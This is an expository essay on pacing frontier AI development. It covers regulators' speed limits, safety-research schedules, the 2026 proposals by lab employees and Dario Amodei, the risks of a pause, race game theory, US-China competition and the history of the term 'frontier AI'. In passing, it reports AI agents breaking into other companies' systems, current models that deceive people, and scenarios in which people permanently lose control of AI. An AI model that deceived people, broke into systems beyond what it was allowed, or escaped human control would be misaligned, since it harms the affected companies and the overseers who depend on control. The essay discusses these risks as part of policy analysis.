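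They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale where it would stop if it ran the technology itself. Companies can still go slower than the cap allows, and one that does so sees value in waiting for bad news, which helps society too. A tax alone can't guarantee as much, because a company that expected large enough profits would pay it and go ahead. The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to keep at every later date.

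The theorem doesn't show how tight the cap should be. The best cap might allow no further growth if the evidence is alarming, or be too loose to affect any company if the evidence is reassuring. The regulator must also be able to measure how far a company has scaled up and stop it at the cap, which is much harder to arrange in practice than to assume in a model.

### What safety research would have to achieve

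A second paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what happens when nobody knows how productive safety research is. In it, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1% and to delay no AI ability by more than 12 months compared with development at full speed.

The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, which has published its own proposals for pacing AI. The scenario starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that does better than top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people lose control of AI for good. Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times to reach that ceiling.

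If safety research is as productive as Gan infers from those judgements, a company that put all its computing power into safety would need about 17 months to do this. The deadline allows 30 months in total, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed.

Gan finds a schedule that needs only slightly more than this minimum. The company first puts all its computing power into safety, then develops its models at the original speed. Its computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts development a year late, it can match the original speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for more safety research.

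If safety research is barely productive enough for this schedule to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, the company can work on safety first for as little as 7.5 months, and customers lose about 4% of the five-year value.

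In this model, a slowdown needs a plan for safety work, because pausing without doing that work could make matters worse. Existing AI systems remain dangerous while people use them. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a month, a year's pause without safety work carries an 11% chance of one.

Gan's paper on computing power gives advocates of speed a better option than denying the danger. A company can do more safety work without slowing its research if it takes the computing power from customers instead. When customers give up 11.5% of their services during the 18 months, a 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%, without delaying any AI ability. For the same loss of services, the best rule Gan tested that also slows research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

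An advocate could therefore accept a large safety budget and still oppose a slowdown. But few people would accept a 51% chance of catastrophe, and the schedule that lowers it to 8% involves a long delay and a much larger loss of services. The percentages in both papers are based on expert guesses, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

### The 2026 proposals for pacing AI

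The dispute moved from models to policy on 28 July 2026, when employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 and lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

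In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, points out that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now. Someone who thinks the current pace is right could sign such a letter to have the option of slowing down if it is ever needed.

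Amodei went further in September and called for an immediate slowdown. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was the OpenAI incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei responds to premise 5 by arguing that extra time is now far more useful than it was. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying them. Current models do show these behaviours, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. His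 reasoning resembles Bostrom's case for pausing late, but he wants to slow down before AGI exists.

In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wider pacing of frontier AI. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, and Amodei said the company might lengthen it.

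Suppose a company needs six months to build a new model at its current speed, and its research speed doubles each time it starts using a new model for research. While it waits to use a new model this way, it continues its research with older ones. The table shows the month in which it finishes each new model. The last column uses the nine-month wait that the AI Futures Project has suggested.

| Model | No wait | 14 days | 75 days | Nine months |
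|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 9 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 12 |
| Third | 10.5 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Fourth | 11.3 | 11.9 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| Fifth | 11.6 | 12.5 | 15.8 | 21.8 |

Without a wait, each model takes half as long as the one before, so mathematically an unlimited number could arrive within a year. Any fixed wait prevents that, because no model can affect research until its wait is over. But a 14-day wait delays the fifth model by less than a month. A 75-day wait delays it by about four months, and new models still arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. To stop the acceleration, a regulator would have to keep lengthening the wait or add a cap on how far each model may go beyond the last, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit would.

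Anthropic has also tried a longer delay, postponing the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In that time it moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. So a company can do useful work with extra time, but the number of issues fixed doesn't show how much the risk of catastrophe fell, and nobody has a way to measure that.

### Lost benefits, protected companies and nervous investors

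The most direct objection to pacing is that it delays cures and growth. If a year's delay has to cut extinction risk by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today, a four-month delay, like the one in the example, has to cut it by a little under 0.3 points. The waiting period would forgo fewer benefits than a halt, because hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models throughout. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei himself opposes a halt, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable".

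David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thinks the proposals protect the companies that make them. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that in September he suggested fears about AI were overblown and becoming "a panic". He also suspected that someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had drawn attention to the issue, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to serve its own interests. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that the companies don't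 need to capture such rules because they wrote them.

Some of Amodei's proposals could shut out competitors. Audits and in-house evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its revenue, so a law that required them of everyone would favour the leaders. The waiting period would do little to shut competitors out, because it restrains only companies whose new models advance the frontier. A rival six months behind could keep working at full speed and catch up.

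Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop most states from passing stricter rules, and he wants companies that follow the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking protection would normally take the opposite position on both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but thinks the plan is too weak. He argues that Amodei hasn't shown that careful work can make the risks very small, only asserted it, and that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence.

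Others doubt that AI companies should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that an unregulated race for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that an earlier call from Anthropic was not genuine and that a slowdown was "literally impossible", partly because Elon Musk would never agree. According to Karpf, Musk has responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, though that doesn't commit him to anything. If these critics are right about the companies' motives, that is a reason for governments to set the pace, but it doesn't show whether a slower pace would be safer.

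Investors pay for data centres years before they know whether the models will earn the money back. If a pause convinced them that governments would not allow stronger models, they could put their money elsewhere, and the engineers and chip factories would turn to other work. AI research lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again around 1990, and took years to recover each time. A one-year pause that set off a similar slump could delay AI by a decade.

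A short, limited delay seems much less likely to drive investors away than an open-ended pause. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the company's waiting period and training delay, although one morning's share price is weak evidence. A company that paused its research could also use the spare computing power to serve customers. Gan cites one leading AI company's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to things other than serving paying customers. Extra sales would bring in money during a pause, but investors who had paid for future models might still leave if the pause had no clear end.

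### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several involve work moving elsewhere. Developers could leave for countries with weaker rules or continue in secret. If the pause exempted national security, research would shift from companies to the military, which would probably put more effort into destructive uses and face less public oversight. Countries that signed an agreement could cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. The common warning that China would overtake the United States is one version of this worry.

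Governments can detect large training projects because these projects need huge numbers of chips. Gan cites research suggesting that inspectors could verify limits on such projects by monitoring chips, and that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or just running one. It is harder to tell whether a company is using its chips to do safety research or to make models more capable.

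Detection would also get harder over time if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Carollo and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a training project that needs 60,000 chips today would need about one after ten years. Bostrom mentions an extreme version of this danger, in which a pause lasts until ordinary computers can run superintelligence and nobody can control who builds it.

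A shorter pause could store up progress and release it all at once, a problem called an overhang. The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months. If companies kept buying chips at that rate during a two-year pause on training, they would have 16 times as much computing power at the end. If better methods also made training three times as efficient each year, that would multiply the total by nine, and the first new model could use the equivalent of 144 times as much computing power as the last one. People would have had no chance to test or get used to the models in between.

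That estimate is probably too high, because companies that couldn't train new models would buy fewer chips. A pause that scared investors away would store up less computing power, so the objections about lost investment and an overhang partly cancel out. Stored-up computing power can even help. In Gan's schedule, the growth in computing power during the safety period lets a company return to its original speed while still doing extra safety work. The danger comes from using all of it at once, so a pause needs rules for how quickly companies may scale up afterwards.

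Governments could also pause at the wrong time or badly. If they paused too early, people might decide that the pause had been pointless and refuse another when they needed one. Badly written rules could burden companies with paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the serious risks. Bostrom adds that if people ignore a warning and no catastrophe follows, they may stop listening to those who gave it. Events since 2023 are mildly reassuring on that last point. That year, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The companies carried on and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later more than a thousand of their own employees called for ways to slow down.

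A campaign for a pause could also polarise the public, push some supporters towards violence, or lead AI companies to work together to play down the risks. In 2026 the leading companies did nearly the opposite and asked for limits, but the White House adviser most involved in the debate dismissed the fears.

The dangers differ with the kind of pause. Bostrom looks most favourably on a pause in which the leading company slows down alone and uses up its lead. That requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but it can't last long. Amodei calls even six weeks "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A national moratorium could last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy and a shift to military work. A strict international ban would leave the fewest places for development to continue, which also makes it the most likely to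 become permanent.

### Whether development would restart

A permanent ban would give up everything that advocates of AI hope for. Bostrom describes how people could drift into one without choosing it. Officials who have to approve a launch might decide each time that today is too soon, like a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge, even though waiting won't make it warmer. Enforcing a worldwide ban could also require powerful surveillance, which might outlast its purpose and which a future government might put to worse uses.

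Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, replies that development would probably restart. The incentives support her view, because researchers would still know how to build the systems, companies would keep pressing for permission to earn money from them, and any large country could end an international ban by leaving it. Bostrom partly agrees. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless one country or international body controlled the decision.

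Historical examples support both sides. Biologists halted some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within about two years. In the United States, construction of new nuclear reactors almost stopped for decades, although other countries kept building them.

A temporary pause can be worthwhile even if there is a small chance that it becomes permanent. Suppose a one-year pause would cut the risk that AI kills everyone from 20% to 15%, and about 0.8% of people would die during that year. For people alive today who hope for much longer lives, the pause is worthwhile if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 5%. If the pause cut the risk only to 18%, that chance would have to be below 2%. Someone who doubts that safety research achieves much therefore has more reason to fear even a temporary pause.

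Anyone who agrees with Grace has more reason to worry about the overhang, because stored-up computing power becomes dangerous only when development restarts. Before a pause begins, a government could set an end date and limit the size of the first models trained afterward. The end date would make an accidental permanent ban less likely, and the size limit would reduce the danger from the overhang by giving researchers a chance to test models of intermediate strength.

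## The claim that nations and companies must race

Many people who accept that a slower pace would be safer still oppose one, because they expect a rival to keep going. They describe AI development as a race, which can mean any of three claims:

1. Rivals are trying to get there first.
2. Whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage.
3. Going faster improves one's own outcome.

Any of these can be true without the others. Phone makers compete to release features first, but the lead rarely lasts more than a season. Two mining companies might tunnel towards the same vein of gold, with the first to reach it keeping it all. Each might still do better by slowing down if fast tunnelling could bring the mountain down on both.

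### The case for racing

The US government's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It proposes to remove regulations, speed up permits for data centres and export American AI to allies. These policies suit a long competition for customers and influence better than a short race with a definite end.

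In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, co-author of the "time of perils" model, described the pursuit of superintelligence as a race with a finish line. He argued that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world therefore depends on who builds it first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes him as capturing the essence of the view it opposes. It defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination.

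In *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch argue that countries have reason to race even if none can win permanently. They compare AI to the contest between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War, in which neither navy could secure a permanent lead but each feared being weaker at any moment. They also argue that economic size decides long wars. In the Second World War, Germany and Japan began with better forces, but the Allies overwhelmed them with larger economies and populations. Prasad and Welch conclude that if AI made China's economy much larger than America's, military power would follow. They think even a brief Chinese lead could be dangerous, because leaders who expected to lose it might feel they had to attack Taiwan while they still had it.

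The strength of the economic argument depends on how much growth AI brings. If AI raises growth from 2% to 4% a year, a country that gets it a year before its rival ends up only about 2% ahead, and the gap stays constant once the rival has it too. If AI raises growth to 30%, a year's lead puts the country about 27% ahead. The gap keeps widening only if the second country never catches up in technology, or if growth keeps accelerating. People who expect AI to add about a percentage point to growth therefore have little economic reason to fear being a year behind. The argument also supports spreading AI through the economy at least as much as it supports training the strongest model.

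President Trump made the case for racing in September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, when he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI wins." Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he wanted to keep America's lead over China and thought winning would help deal with the risks. He accepted that some regulation was needed but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

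The idea that winning helps with safety deserves more attention than Trump gave it. A country with a two-year lead can spend a year on safety and still be first, but a country level with its rival would fall behind if it did the same. Someone who thinks a democracy would handle superintelligence more carefully than a dictatorship has a good reason to want the democracy ahead. But a lead makes AI safer only if the country ahead is willing to give up some of it to work on safety.

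### Why both sides speed up

Game theorists use a payoff table to describe the incentive to race. The numbers below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of the case for racing. In each cell, the first number is the value to country A and the second is the value to country B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

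If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

Small changes to the numbers produce different games. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for the changes in the second, third and fourth rows below, one after another. The last row uses the original numbers, except that a shared race is worse than losing.

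| Assumption | Both hold back | Only you race | Only your rival races | Both race | Your best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Race if you have any doubt about your rival |
| Cooperation also brings gains | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Do what your rival does |
| Racing together is worse than losing | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 | Do the opposite of your rival |

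In the second row, both sides lose more by racing, but neither can gain by stopping alone, so showing that a race is dangerous may not be enough to stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely mostly on the fourth row, where countries that hold back can also work together on safety and lower the risk of war. With that row's numbers, holding back is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the one-third threshold is illustrative.

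The last row shows a game of chicken. If losing to China would be bad but extinction would be much worse, a country that was certain China would race should hold back. Few supporters of racing accept those rankings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

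### How the prize and the number of companies change the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and every precaution slows a team down. The fastest team wins, and its precautions determine the chance that its AI is safe. Every team values a disaster at zero. The model also includes enmity, meaning how much a team dislikes seeing another team win safely.

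Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and the leader could make its AI 20 percentage points safer than its rival's and still finish level. If each team thinks the other's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, the leader can go no higher than a 20% chance of safety, because if it took more care, the rival would drop all precautions and overtake it. If each values the other's safe victory at half its own, the leader can go up to 40%, because the rival would rather let it win than cut its own safety below 20%. At four-fifths, the leader can make its AI completely safe. In this model, with the same technology and the same lead, the chance of disaster can be 80% or zero, depending on how much the teams mind losing to each other.

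Reducing the prize can have a similar effect, because a company that would keep less of it has less reason to cut safety to win it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that promise to give away much of any enormous profit.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom. If the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies put a larger share into speed, and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

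An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it and nothing to the others. Every company loses 200 in a catastrophe, and whoever builds AGI has a 10% chance of causing one. A company therefore expects 70 if it wins (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200) and −20 if a rival wins. With *N* evenly matched companies, each expects 90/*N* − 20, which is 2.5 with four companies and −2 with five. All five would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a company that quits while the other four carry on expects −20, so each stays in. In the full model, the risk also rises with the number of companies.

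Making the catastrophe worse doesn't weaken the incentive to win. If it reduced every company's payoff by 400, a company would expect 50 from winning and −40 from losing, and the difference would still be 90. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same in a model of the race to AGI, where a catastrophe that hits everyone cancels out of each side's decision. It cancels out only if someone will build the system anyway, so a company whose withdrawal would make others stop has to count the whole danger.

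Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources also make AGI safer if there are fewer than a critical number of companies, but more dangerous if there are more.

Each company weighs winning today against staying in the race. When companies expect to gain from AGI on average, its earlier arrival makes staying in the race more valuable. Each then has less need to win immediately and can put a larger share of its resources into safety. When they expect to lose on average, earlier arrival makes staying in the race worse because the loss comes sooner. Winning is then the only way to come out ahead, so companies put more of their resources into speed.

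A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few companies. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that governments might do better to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. Fewer companies would then control advanced AI, which is the outcome that people worried about concentrated power most want to avoid. The model also offers a less cynical explanation than regulatory capture for why AI companies ask for regulation. A rule that binds every company relieves each one of the pressure to cut safety.

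### How much of the speed comes from racing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much slower companies would go if they could agree on a pace. The model adds competition between three labs to a scenario from Gan's work on risk ceilings, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three labs in their joint interest, development would take 69 months and carry about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

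Two forces drive the labs in this model. Each lab wants the commercial prize for arriving first, and each counts the damage a catastrophe would do to its own business but not to the other two labs' businesses. When Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90% of the gap in risk closes. Averaging over both orders of removal, Gan attributes 65% of the gap to the contest, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

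These figures don't measure how strongly real labs want to win, because Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research and then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. If labs put that much into research for some other reason, such as doubting that the danger is real, the prize explains less of their behavior.

Gan's model is useful for comparing remedies. When one lab slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than from a rule for everyone. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as described by UChicago Harris, competitors also slow down when one company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, if every lab published its discoveries at once, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the agreed pace. But foreign rivals would see the discoveries too, so a government that fears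 China would probably oppose publication.

### When rivals can stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of two companies that each decide when to stop permanently.

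If the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each company continues whatever the other does. If the risk is high, each wants to stop as long as the other does too. Both stop when each can immediately see what the other has done. A company that stops knows its rival will notice and stop as well, because the extra profit from going on alone is no longer worth the danger.

Slow or unreliable information can keep rival companies from stopping before a disaster. If a company learns of its rival's stop only after a long delay, stopping first does little good, and both may continue. Both may also continue if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help at first, because it can tempt each company to wait until it has seen the other stop.

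In a second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let companies slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. When risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, they keep pace with safety research, and in between, either pattern can persist. Restraint is easier when safety research is faster, and harder when companies can hide their newest models, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before the others respond.

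These results are more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, but they depend on rivals agreeing that the danger is high. A company that thinks the risk is 1% will race against one that thinks it is 30%. Researchers at RAND built a deliberately neutral model of how governments weigh the benefit of moving first against dangers such as uncontrolled AI and war. Their results suggest that governments will continue to have an incentive to accelerate.

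### Whether a lead would last

The argument about superintelligence depends mostly on Claim 2. If arriving six months late means permanent defeat, almost any risk can seem worth taking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance would be decisive. An army with very advanced AI might defeat one with today's AI but not one whose systems are only slightly behind its own. A decisive advantage could require a lead of many generations of models, which is much harder to achieve than being first.

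A leader's advances can also leak. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged that AI companies couldn't prevent a well-funded state from stealing their models. Racing with weak security can therefore also speed up a rival. A country that spent six months securing its models might keep more of its lead than one that spent the time training a better model that a rival could steal.

The best reply is that AI may speed up its own development, so a small lead can become a very large one. Suppose a company's first new model takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last. By month 12, when a competitor six months behind finishes its first, the leader could in theory have finished any number of models. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would shrink this advantage along with the danger. With a 75-day wait for each model, the leader would have finished only two by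 month 12.

But the leader gains from such a surge only if it stays in control of the AI, which is hardest during a surge. Belief in a decisive prize is also dangerous, because a country that expects to lose everything when its rival finishes has a strong reason to sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres first. Some strategists hope that mutual threats of this kind would deter everyone from seeking the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time but worry that a false alarm about a hidden project could start a war.

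### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) was the first detailed criticism of the race framing. It distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race, of actually racing, and of somebody winning. The talk can do harm even if nobody is racing. An official who believes the country is in a race may see safety rules as a disadvantage and distrust offers to cooperate. Foreign officials who hear the same talk may start the programme that the speakers warned about.

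According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ó hÉigeartaigh found in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that neither China's public statements nor the evidence on its investment supported the view that it was racing to AGI. They add other signs that no such race had begun by mid-2025. Governments were spending little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies gave away their models. They argue that a country that races anyway may convince its rival that it must race too.

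This criticism is much stronger for countries than for companies. Claim 1 is clearly true among companies. American AI companies compete openly for customers and staff, and their leaders say competition makes it hard to slow down alone. The evidence about China is also inconclusive, since a government could keep a serious programme secret. But it would struggle to hide the huge data centres such a programme would probably need, and those who say China is racing still have to produce evidence.

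Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless, and they reply that such certainty is unrealistic. Their argument therefore depends on the country being able to influence its opponent, so it will not persuade advocates of racing who think China's plans are fixed.

### China and the United States in 2026

China's response to the September slowdown calls gave some support to both sides. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to develop AI jointly and openly. China neither offered to slow down nor said that it intended to win.

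That response should not be read as a refusal to slow down, because Amodei's essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). His plan is coherent, because keeping China short of chips would give American companies time to slow down safely. But he also said that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, and a government is less likely to cooperate with a plan designed to keep it behind.

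Data centres provide the clearest evidence of the size of America's lead. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If computing capacity doubles every six months, that gap equals about 23 months of growth. The estimate compares two sites rather than two countries, and computing power is only part of what makes a good model. Castillo and Chan write that Chinese models are, by some measures, as capable as the most advanced American ones, and often cheaper.

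The data-centre gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that China is putting everything into a race to AGI. But American export controls and Huawei's limited chip production would hold China back even if it wanted to race, so the gap doesn't show that it lacks the desire. The gap does suggest that a US delay of a few months would not by itself give China the larger computing base. The best argument against such a delay is that the two countries' models are similar in quality, so a lead of a few months in capability could disappear during a pause of the same length.

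The US and Chinese governments have left some room for cooperation. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that, after a summit in Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Days later, Trump rejected calls for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

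In the same week, the White House announced a voluntary accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies accepted safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan points out that audits may make each system safer but do not reduce what each company gains from going faster.

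The incident channel with China has a similar gap. It could help each government learn about the other's accidents and prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it would not let either check how quickly the other is developing AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals need that information before it is in their interest to stop.

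## The description of AI as a frontier to be explored

Describing AI as a frontier fits the argument from growth and benefit more closely than describing it as a race. People who call AI a frontier focus on what there is to gain, and exploration doesn't require a rival, whereas those who call it a race mostly warn about what happens to the loser. But "frontier" has three meanings in debates about AI, and people easily switch between them.

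### Three meanings of "frontier"

| Meaning | Typical use | What it suggests about cost |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable models | "Frontier models need safety tests" | Nothing either way |
| The most an economy or company can produce with what it has | A diagram in an economics textbook | More of one thing means less of another |
| Open territory | "A new frontier of discovery" | The gains are there for whoever arrives |

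Economists say a bakery is on its frontier when its oven is full and it can bake more bread only by baking fewer cakes. If the oven is half empty, it can bake more of both. Mowshowitz uses the word this way when he writes that AI companies are "not on the Pareto frontier" in safety. He thinks they do so little safety work that doing more would also increase their sales. If he is right, they can do more safety work without losing sales until they reach the frontier.

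The White House's AI Action Plan uses "frontier" in two of these senses. It opens with President Trump's words about "a new frontier of scientific discovery" and later directs officials to test "frontier models" for national security risks. It promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance". But the plan justifies removing regulations mainly by the need to beat rivals, and relies little on the idea of open territory.

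Defining frontier models by rank creates a problem for rule-makers. According to Wakefield's *Frontier Panic* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would stop counting as frontier once a better one had been in wide use for a year, though it would be as dangerous as before. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced current models, but warns that AI governance shouldn't focus only on those.

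### How "frontier AI" became a policy term

*Frontier AI* (Making Science Public, 2023), by the language scholar Brigitte Nerlich, traces the history of the phrase "frontier AI". Americans were already writing about "frontier technology" in 1955, with guided missiles as the example. "Frontier AI" began to appear in news reports around 2018, many of them Chinese, and meant little more than advanced research. The earliest academic article Nerlich found was a 2019 article about medicine by Chinese researchers.

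The phrase took on a more alarming meaning in July 2023, when a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, a few of them from OpenAI, defined frontier AI as highly capable models that might pose "severe risks to public safety". Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum the same month. By September the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it hosted an AI Safety Summit focused on frontier AI. Nerlich compares "frontier" to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, because people can hear it as either pioneering or dangerous.

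Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, complained that the government had let industry set the agenda, using a term that OpenAI had coined and focusing on risks that were "mostly imaginary". Nerlich's examples from 2018 suggest that OpenAI did not coin the term. His complaint about the risks has also become harder to defend, since OpenAI's own agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. His better point was that a summit on the most capable models had less time for the use of AI in policing, schools and workplaces.

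### Sanders and Schneier's argument

Jacobin's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay by Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, attacks the idea of AI as open territory. Their argument has four steps:

1. Frontiers seem to offer growth without cost.
2. The American frontier had terrible costs, and they fell on people whom the popular story left out.
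3. AI also has costs that its owners push onto others, including data workers, authors and the environment.
4. Talk of a frontier therefore works as a "permission structure", an excuse for breaking rules and taking what belongs to others.

Sanders and Schneier model the last step on the California gold rush. Miners trespassed on public land in the 1840s, and the authorities let them keep private claims to the gold they found there. They think Uber and Airbnb repeated the pattern by ignoring local taxi and hotel laws, and that AI companies are doing it again.

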